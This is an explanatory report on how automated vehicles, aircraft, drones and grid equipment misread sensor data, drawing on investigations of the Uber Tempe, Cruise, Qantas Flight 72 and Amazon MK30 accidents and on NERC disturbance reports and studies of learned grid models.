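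Suppose, for example, that two groups of cars each have 100 crashes that require towing, and airbags deploy in 40 of each group's crashes. Counting only the 40 for one group and all 100 for the other makes the first look 60% safer, although the groups are identical. The senators say Tesla could have avoided this mismatch by using federal data on airbag crashes. They also object that Tesla compared its cars with an American fleet that is much older on average and has fewer modern safety features.

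Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at impact or during the previous five seconds. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds, and NHTSA's visibility investigation uses 15. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150, 900 and 450 metres in those periods. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before the car hits it, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. A 30-second period includes such crashes, but also some that the driver caused after taking control.

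These criticisms show that the claimed advantage is unreliable. Tesla has not published the data needed to correct the comparison, so the criticisms do not establish that FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

### Missing miles and missing causes

The Standing General Order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports alone. NHTSA defends the system as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. The senators want NHTSA to make companies report mileage, road type and operating conditions, as well as near misses and traffic violations.

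The visibility investigation would need the mileage driven in poor visibility as well as the total. Suppose Teslas had covered a billion miles on FSD, 1% of them in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes in those conditions would be one per 111 million miles overall, but one per 1.1 million miles in poor visibility. To judge the second figure, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions. Its July request for monthly mileage in each driving mode would supply only part of the data it needs.

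A Tesla post claims that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is 100 million miles in about 12 hours. That total includes miles driven without Full Self-Driving (FSD), and even the safety record of FSD miles alone would depend on the drivers supervising the software. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, only the remaining one can appear in the crash record. A low crash rate for supervised FSD would therefore be weak evidence of how safe the software would be without a driver.

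Robotaxi records also leave out dangerous conditions because a company can keep its cars off the road. Waymo's restrictions after the flood reduce the risk to passengers, but also the evidence about how its cars handle flooded roads. If human drivers still have to drive through a storm while robotaxis wait for it to pass, comparing annual crash rates makes the robotaxis look better for a reason unrelated to their perception.

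Some of the worst crashes may be the least likely to produce data. Tesla acknowledges that a poor mobile connection or damage to a car's communication equipment can prevent the company from capturing an event. Automatically collected statistics could therefore omit a crash severe enough to destroy that equipment, although police or lawyers might still tell Tesla about it.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. NHTSA found no collisions in the braking case, but these deaths are a reason not to treat unnecessary stops as harmless. However, a car that stopped for a nonexistent obstacle and one that stopped because its driver no longer responded to alerts would look the same in the published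 record.

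## Accident reports from roads and aviation

Fleet records rarely show what a vehicle's software registered in the seconds before a crash, but accident investigators can sometimes work this out from the vehicle's own recordings. They have done so in detail for a pedestrian's death in Arizona, a pedestrian's injury in San Francisco and an airliner's sudden dive off Western Australia. The published findings on two delivery drones that crashed in Oregon are much less detailed.

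Accident reports help to distinguish measurement errors, where the sensor or its electronics deliver a wrong value, from interpretation errors, where the software produces a wrong result from data that were good enough.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system that used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of how the system labelled the woman and predicted her path.

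| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
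| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 108 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Even within the system's limits on braking, the SUV could have stopped in just over 40 metres. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, but the radar and lidar compensated for the darkness, as sensor fusion is meant to do. The system reported no sensor failures.

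The software predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software usually treated the newly labelled object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same, the software assumed the object would move in a way typical of its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Neither prediction matched the path of someone walking across the road.

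Even if the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software gave such pedestrians no goal. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept that label long enough to measure the movement.

The SUV was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, which the system classed as an emergency. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The SUV covered about 19 of the 22 metres during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false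 alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Since it could not, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. If the SUV had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If the brakes had responded instantly, it would have stopped at that rate in about 21 metres, just short of her. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

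The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the SUV enough for her to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gave as the pedestrian feature's upper limit.

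The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds to one second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

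Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when it cannot avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking system switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The SUV was then over 75 metres away, so it would have had enough room to stop. But Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so a successful rerun is weak evidence that the software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

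### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and submitted the analysis, with many passages redacted, to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

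The robotaxi had correctly labelled and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. It checked whether either would enter its path, but not whether one might hit the other. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The robotaxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before reaching her, which cut its speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have reacted too late. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software that braked in response to that first collision would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent concludes that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had braked in response to the first, but the redactions make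 its reasoning hard to follow.

The second error came after the impact.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to resistance from her body |
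| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software inferred which side of the car had been hit from where it had last tracked an object. The woman was lying close in front of the car, but the lidars used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It treated the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

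The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The computer read the digital map exactly as stored, including the mistake.

The software's changing labels for the pedestrian resemble those in Tempe, but Exponent ruled them out as a cause of the car's second movement because, after a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. The software needed the pedestrian's location, and the one it had was wrong.

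The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. It classified the wheel-speed mismatch that eventually stopped the car as a vehicle malfunction, so it never recognised that the car was dragging a person. Exponent thinks an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

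Exponent found no hardware fault that could have contributed. But the lidars had an incomplete view, so this was partly a measurement problem. The software made it worse by acting on an uncertain position as if it were reliable. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane, but it is dangerous when the software has not located the person.

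According to a letter from NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 driverless vehicles on 7 November 2023 and said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this case.

The reconstruction depends entirely on data from Cruise, and Exponent says it cannot guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. Koopman (2024), a separate study of the crash and its aftermath, draws mainly on the same filing, so it cannot independently confirm the timeline. The filing also contains a law firm's report on how Cruise dealt with regulators. At the first meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, often over a poor internet connection, without mentioning that the car had dragged the woman. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

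### Qantas Flight 72, October 2008

The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning. The accident is relevant here because false sensor values got through the filter that those rules included to catch them.

The values were readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when they register a dangerously high angle. Three separate units sent the angle to the computers. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how the filter worked.

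The computers normally compared all three units and used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new values and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. A single spike, whether short or long, therefore had no effect.

After the 1.2 seconds, however, the computers treated the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid, so a second short spike at exactly that moment entered the average. The table follows Airbus's simulation of the first dive.

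| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike, and the rest of the 1.2 seconds | False, then normal | About 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| End of the 1.2 seconds, during the second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The computers' filter also limited how fast the angle could change, to smooth out sudden jumps. This prolonged the error because the angle took time to return to its true value after the spike ended.

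Averaging also made an impossible value look possible. The computers switched off their stall protection if the angle they were using went above 30°. The false 50.6° was above this limit, but its average with the correct 2.3° was below it, so the protection stayed on. If the computers had used the middle of the three units' values, they would have got about 2.3°, because the other two units were working normally.

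The stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4°. A second function, which counteracts the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. According to the ATSB, the dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

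As a further check, each flight computer had two channels that calculated the elevator commands separately. The channels read the angle at slightly different times, so the spike made them disagree, and control of the elevators passed to another computer about two seconds after the dive began. This backup protected the aircraft if one computer broke, but all the computers used the same filter and so had the same gap in their rules. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of spikes got through and caused a second, milder dive.

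The sensors outside the aircraft were probably not at fault. The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, as if it had sent out an altitude labelled as an angle. The value itself could still be accurate. This kind of error can affect any computer that handles digitised data. Unlike noise, which usually shifts a reading slightly, a wrong label can replace the reading with an unrelated number.

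The ATSB could not find out what triggered the fault. It considered software bugs, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference, among other causes, and found each unlikely. It had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Although the trigger was unknown, Airbus redesigned the filter so that false data from any one unit no longer affect it, according to a safety notice from the ATSB (2011).

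### Amazon's delivery drones in Oregon, December 2024

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Pendleton, Oregon, after their software registered a landing while they were still in the air and their propellers shut off. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* gives their height as more than 200 feet.

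RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces NTSB record WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. The NTSB's official one-sentence finding does not mention lidar or rain.

Both come from a Bloomberg story based on other NTSB documents. According to Unmanned Airspace's summary of the story, the lidar gave faulty readings, rain made them worse, and the software update had made the sensors more sensitive. But Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The record lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), meaning that visibility was good enough to fly by sight. This is often true in light rain, so the entry does not show whether it rained.

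Rain is therefore unconfirmed as a trigger, although the role of the software update is not in dispute. Rain is plausible because a more sensitive lidar is more likely to register echoes from drops just below the drone. Amazon acknowledged a similar problem with dust in a blog post about its operation near Phoenix, quoted in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The company said dust could cause inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases".

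Earlier Amazon drones also detected landings with "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground. Amazon left these off the MK30. A squat switch would have shown no contact at 200 feet, regardless of the lidar reading.

Amazon replied that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, according to Slashdot's summary of the Bloomberg story. After the crashes it changed the altitude system, and the FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025. A spokesperson told Claims Journal that the drones now use multiple sensor inputs and that this eliminates the possibility of a false lidar reading causing an accident, but declined to explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether dust or rain could cause errors in several of those inputs at once.

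Software might also have rejected the false altitude without an extra sensor. An object dropped from 200 feet takes about 3.5 seconds to reach the ground, even with no air resistance. If the altitude reading fell to zero faster than that, it showed a physically impossible descent. The published findings do not include how quickly the reading changed, so it is unclear whether this check would have worked.

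### Measurement, interpretation and the missing check

| Accident | Measurement | Interpretation | Check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Good enough to detect the woman 5.6 seconds before impact | Wrong labels and predicted paths | A separate emergency brake; an attentive operator |
| Cruise | Incomplete, as the lidars detected only a raised leg | Frontal impact registered as a side impact | Making sure that nobody was under the car before moving |
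| Qantas | False values from one of three units | Filter accepted a false value as valid | Comparing the three units again after 1.2 seconds |
| Amazon | False altitude, with the trigger in dispute | Software registered a landing in mid-air | A landing switch, or a limit on how fast altitude can change |

Only the Uber crash was clearly an interpretation error alone. In the other three, the software received false or incomplete information and then relied on it too much. The two kinds of error are also hard to separate for the drones, because a lidar's output already depends on software that selects which echoes to use. If the update changed that software, the false altitude was arguably an interpretation error inside the sensor.

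None of the investigators blamed ordinary random noise. Better cameras or quieter electronics would not have made Uber's software keep the woman's previous positions or corrected Cruise's map. The drones are the most likely exception, because a lidar that filtered out weak echoes might not have registered a false altitude.

In at least three of the accidents, the vehicle had other information that contradicted the error. Uber's system had several seconds of positions showing someone crossing the road, Cruise's side camera showed the woman's legs, and two of the three units on the Airbus gave the correct angle. Redundancy helps only if the software uses the second source when the first one fails.

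Each missing check would also have caused problems, such as the false alarms and conflicting brake commands that Uber wanted to avoid. A robotaxi that always stays put after a collision will sometimes block an ambulance. A broken landing switch could leave a drone's propellers spinning on the ground next to a person. A designer has to choose between checks before knowing which error will occur, though it is easy to see after an accident which check would have prevented it.

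### How often such failures happen

Accident reports explain how a failure happened but give little evidence of how common it is, because investigators choose cases mainly when someone was hurt or something was destroyed. Even some known failures never get a detailed investigation. Flying reports, for example, that the NTSB decided not to investigate a later incident involving an Amazon drone in Texas.

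Harmless failures usually go unreported. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds, more than five times as long as in the final approach. Nobody was crossing, so there was no collision. The NTSB knows about that glance only because it watched the video after the crash. Uber's software may likewise have changed its labels for many other pedestrians who were not in the SUV's way.

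Uber's test vehicles had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance can't fairly be compared with the much lower human average of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, because the death is the reason for choosing this route and period. A fair estimate would have to include all of Uber's test driving, and probably that of other companies whose cars had killed no one, and it would still rest on a single death.

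The Qantas report is the only one of the four with a good basis for estimating a rate. The ATSB knew of one such dive in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 5 million hours and one in 1.1 billion. The unit had malfunctioned in this way three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and two of those times the aircraft did not dive. Without those two harmless cases, it would have looked as if the fault always caused a dive.

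Counting accident reports by their official cause would not give a reliable total of perception failures either. The probable cause of the Tempe crash is a distracted operator, so this count would miss it, even though the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

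## Power grid disturbances and experiments on noisy grid data

Equipment on a power grid often has to act on a measurement within a few hundredths of a second, before anyone can check it. It mainly measures voltage, current, frequency and phase. In North America the voltage rises and falls 60 times a second, so the normal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency drops when customers use more power than generators supply. Phase is how far the voltage is through its cycle at a given moment, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees in a full cycle. The difference in phase between two places largely determines how much power flows between them.

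When a short circuit, or fault, occurs on a line, protective relays open the circuit breakers around it, usually within about three cycles (50 milliseconds) in the disturbances described here. If the frequency falls, generators automatically raise their output. If it falls too far, relays disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Human operators make the slower decisions, such as which reserves to call on.

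Learned models mainly support the operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes their use in forecasting and in giving operators real-time recommendations. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades and that large language models are newer. His slides also show that ordinary weather can set off many alarms. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm tool that runs an AI model on local computers. A bad recommendation from such a tool does harm only if an operator follows it, but an operator facing many alarms may not have time to check it.

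### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 faults in one day. The relays cleared all of them normally, but after a 2.5-cycle fault at 11:45, solar plants over a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW), roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss to how the plants' own equipment responded to the fault, which had not disconnected any of them. The report is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards.

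Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into alternating current in step with the grid. The inverter stays in step using a phase-locked loop, a control that continually tracks the phase of the grid's voltage and calculates its frequency. About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and shut down, although the true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz.

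The error arose because a fault can make the phase jump. An instrument can calculate frequency from how far the phase advances in a given time. At 60 Hz it advances 360 degrees in one cycle, which takes 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose a fault suddenly sets the phase back by 20 degrees. An instrument that measures over one cycle then finds an advance of only 340 degrees and calculates 60 × 340/360, or 56.7 Hz. If it measures over six cycles, it finds 2,140 degrees instead of 2,160 and calculates 59.4 Hz. For a backward jump of θ degrees and a window of n cycles,

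calculated frequency = 60 × (1 − θ/360n)

With a one-cycle window, any backward jump of more than 18 degrees gives a reading below 57 Hz. The 20-degree figure is only an illustration. A phase-locked loop tracks the phase continuously instead of counting whole cycles, but a jump distorts its frequency reading in the same way.

The voltage really had jumped, so neither random noise nor a broken sensor caused the error. The inverters wrongly treated a brief distortion as a change in the frequency of the whole grid. They followed fixed rules and used no learned model.

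They were set to shut down after 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, which left no time for the reading to recover. The reliability standard listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below, and many manufacturers took this to mean the equipment had to disconnect. NERC wanted the standard to make clear that it only allowed disconnection, and only if the equipment needed protection. Disconnecting also makes a genuine drop in frequency worse, since the grid is already short of power.

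The evidence for this explanation is good. Manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters, and one model calculated a frequency very close to the 57 Hz limit. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers in the investigation, but the frequency error affected only one manufacturer's products.

That manufacturer agreed to a delay of five seconds before its inverters disconnect for low frequency, and two seconds for high frequency. The inverters now disconnect only if the calculated frequency stays beyond the limit for the whole delay, and a phase jump disturbs it for only a few cycles. In a genuine collapse, the inverters would supply power for up to five seconds longer, which helps the grid as long as the equipment can withstand it. A five-second delay would not work for a car detecting a pedestrian,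 because the car would hit the pedestrian before responding.

The delay addressed only part of the loss. About 450 MW more was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. They then took about two minutes to return to full output. Another 100 MW or so shut down because of excess current, and the manufacturers had not established why.

### Later disturbances

NERC warned the industry in June 2017. Owners' replies showed that over 6,200 MW of solar capacity, 37% of the total they reported, was susceptible to the frequency error. By 9 October, the manufacturer had corrected more than 97% of its inverters on California's transmission grid. That day, another wildfire caused two faults, and solar output fell by 682 MW and then by 937 MW.

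No inverter shut down because of frequency this time, according to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). (WECC oversees reliability in the western grid.) Voltage spikes lasting less than a quarter of a cycle caused most of the shutdowns. In one recording, the voltage exceeded 1.4 times its normal peak for about a millisecond. The inverters compared individual samples with a limit intended for a filtered voltage, which a spike that short would barely have changed. The correction to the frequency settings had worked, but the voltage settings still made inverters react too quickly.

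| Disturbance | Output lost | Cause or finding |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2016 | 1,178 MW | Phase jump taken for low frequency |
| California, October 2017 | 937 MW | Very short voltage spikes |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | About 1,110 MW of solar | Phase shifts and voltage spikes |
| Four in the West, March to June 2024 | 532 to 1,046 MW each | In one, an update had restored old settings |

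The Odessa disturbance began with a failed part at a gas-fired power station and affected plants up to 200 miles away. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021) attributes the largest share of the lost output, 389 MW, to a setting that shut inverters down when the phase shifted by about 10 degrees. Phase jumps normally weaken with distance, so it is surprising that such distant inverters registered one that large. *Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip* investigates why.

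The frequency error also recurred on a small scale. Inverters producing 48 MW at one plant shut down for low frequency, although the grid's frequency never fell below about 59.8 Hz. At another plant, a relay disconnected 21 MW after measuring the frequency over three cycles. NERC concluded that the relay had calculated correctly for that window, but its owner had set it to act without delay, although the manufacturer recommended waiting at least five cycles.

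Most of the owners planned no changes afterwards, and several replied that their plants had "operated as designed". In a sense they were right, because much of the equipment had followed its settings. The manufacturer of the inverters with the 10-degree setting was removing that setting from existing plants only on request.

CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes plants whose improved settings reverted to the old ones during a firmware update, which allowed them to shut down in one of the four disturbances of 2024. Another of the four occurred after nine in the evening, when solar plants were producing almost nothing. The losses came mostly from wind farms and batteries, which also use inverters, so the problem isn't confined to solar power.

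NERC counts ten large disturbances since 2016, with unexpected losses of nearly 15,000 MW in total, about two-thirds of them between 2020 and 2024. The number of inverters has grown quickly, so the increase doesn't show that each inverter has become less reliable. In May 2025 NERC issued its highest-level alert. According to pv magazine's *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation’s power grid reliability council* (2025), one difficulty is that grid planners without access to an inverter's settings cannot collect or adjust them.

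In July 2025, American regulators approved a new standard for staying connected through faults. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), from a working group on inverters, records that a project to revise the standard had already begun by February 2026. In April, WECC staff told the same group that such disturbances were continuing, and that the causes were still mostly settings rather than equipment limits (ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026)). However, the American Public Power Association (2026) reports NERC's finding that the North American system as a whole continued to perform reliably in 2025.

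### State estimation

Operators need to know the state of the whole grid, but their instruments cover only parts of it and make errors. In state estimation, software therefore looks for the voltages and phase angles that best fit all the measurements, given a model of the network. The difference between a measurement and its fitted value is called the residual. The software usually minimises the sum of the squared residuals, giving more weight to more accurate meters. If a residual is too large, the software rejects that measurement and fits the rest again.

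Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a substation and two lines carry away 60 MW and 40 MW. The 60 MW line has two meters, and one of them, meter A, is faulty and reads 75 MW. All the meters have equal weight.

| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 MW | 103 MW | −3 |
| First outgoing line, meter A | 75 MW | 66 MW | +9 |
| First outgoing line, meter B | 60 MW | 66 MW | −6 |
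| Second outgoing line | 40 MW | 37 MW | +3 |

The faulty meter has the largest residual. Once the software removes that meter's reading, the other three fit perfectly, at 100, 60 and 40 MW. The method needs spare measurements. Without meter B, the remaining three residuals would all be the same size, so the software could detect an error but not identify which meter to reject.

The residuals measure only how well the readings agree with the model, and wrong readings can agree with it too. If the incoming meter and both meters on the first outgoing line all read 15 MW too high, they show 115, 75 and 75 MW. These readings are consistent with 40 MW on the second line, so every residual is zero and the software accepts them. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that someone who knew the network model and could alter enough measurements could exploit this weakness. Security researchers call this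 a false data injection attack.

Independent random errors are very unlikely to line up in this way, so an attacker needs both knowledge and access. Once the attack succeeds, fitting the data again doesn't help because no accepted measurement contradicts the error. On Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, the filter had two correct sensors to compare with the false one.

Missing data is a more routine problem. According to a figure cited in *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning* (2025), about 10% to 30% of PMU measurements at China Southern Power Grid, one of China's main grid companies, are anomalous or missing in daily operation.

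A learned model can fill some of the gaps. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) tested one on a simulated grid with 118 nodes, 11 of which had PMUs that could fail. The average error rose when one PMU failed but hardly rose further when more did. Results on a grid of 2,000 nodes were similar. The model replaces a missing measurement with values from a statistical description of the data, which probably explains why the error levels off. Typical values are a good guess in normal operation, but they could be badly wrong during a disturbance, when operators most need the estimate. The researchers also averaged the error over all combinations of failed units (55 for two failures), which can hide a few bad combinations.

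### Learned models with noisy and missing data

*Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of noise with missing instruments. Its model, made of decision trees, identifies the type of fault from the readings of three PMUs. The standard noise level was a total vector error of 1%, a measure that combines errors in size and phase. A phase error alone reaches 1% at 0.57 degrees, which a clock error of 27 microseconds would cause.

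The table gives the model's accuracy on three simulated local networks.

| Condition | 13 nodes | 34 nodes | 123 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at the 1% noise level | 92.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| Trained at low electricity demand, tested at high demand | 89.7% | 95.3% | 87.2% |
| Trained with less noise, tested at the 1% level | 88.0% | 95.8% | 86.2% |
| One PMU lost, average | 86.3% | 93.5% | 81.7% |

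The first and third rows have the same test noise, so the difference between them, about four points on two of the networks, comes from training. The measurements still contained the information, but the model had not learned to use it at that noise level. The researchers recommend training at the highest noise level expected in service.

Losing an instrument did more damage. On the largest network, the loss of one PMU raised the error rate from 10% to about 18%. With two of the three PMUs missing, average accuracy on the networks fell to between 68% and 80%, or between 55% and 67% for the worst pair. More training on noisy data can't replace missing measurements, although other instruments may supply some of the same information.

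*Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems* (2026) compares six kinds of model trained on data with 2% to 5% noise and reports better results, with precision and recall above 99%. Two of the six, including a neural network designed for sequences, fluctuated moderately when classifying faults. But the image experiments by Geirhos and colleagues showed that training on one kind of noise can carry over poorly to another, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle a phase jump or a failed clock.

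The effect of a missing measurement also depends on the task. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), removing the current measurements did the most harm to a model that located faults, but hardly affected one that classified them. Losing data from one of the grid's three phases clearly reduced the classifier's accuracy, which makes sense because the type of fault depends on which phases are involved. Gaps of 5 to 20 milliseconds had only minor effects on either model.

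Deliberate changes to grid data can do far more damage than ordinary noise, as they do with images. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) explains that learned models can quickly judge whether a grid's voltage will remain stable in the moments after a disturbance, while older direct methods are harder to apply to complex grids. *QSTAformer* (2025) studies one such model. Under one attack, made with only partial knowledge of the model, its accuracy fell to about 20%. If the model chooses only between stable and unstable, that is well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

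After the researchers retrained the model on attacked examples, its accuracy was at least 95%, a loss of no more than five points. That is a large recovery, but they report it for the kinds of attack they studied, and a new kind might still succeed. An attacker also has to alter data on its way to the model, and the researchers tested the effects of doing so but not how difficult it would be.

### How far to trust a simulated grid

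These experiments depend on simulation because serious faults are rare and operators cannot short-circuit a real grid thousands of times to collect examples. The physics of lines and transformers is well understood, so a simulated network is a fair way to compare two models on the same faults. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* lists several limits, including a single network layout, a lack of field data and a restriction to short circuits.

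More seriously, the simulation may leave out how the connected equipment behaves. In its study of the Blue Cut Fire, NERC simulated solar plants across the western grid, but the software could not represent the error in calculating frequency that had caused the largest part of the loss. A model trained on that simulation would have had no examples of such an event.

Different reasonable assumptions can also change the estimated risk that a disturbance will disconnect customers. WECC simulated an extreme case in which every inverter with a voltage below 90% of normal shut down and stayed off. The grid lost about 7,200 MW and its frequency fell to 59.37 Hz, low enough to trigger the automatic disconnection of customers. The utility Southern California Edison simulated a similar case with other assumptions about generators and demand. In that simulation, the grid lost 5,563 MW, the frequency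 fell only to 59.62 Hz, and the risk of disconnecting customers was smaller. NERC considered the case highly unlikely because inverters don't generally shut down at that voltage.

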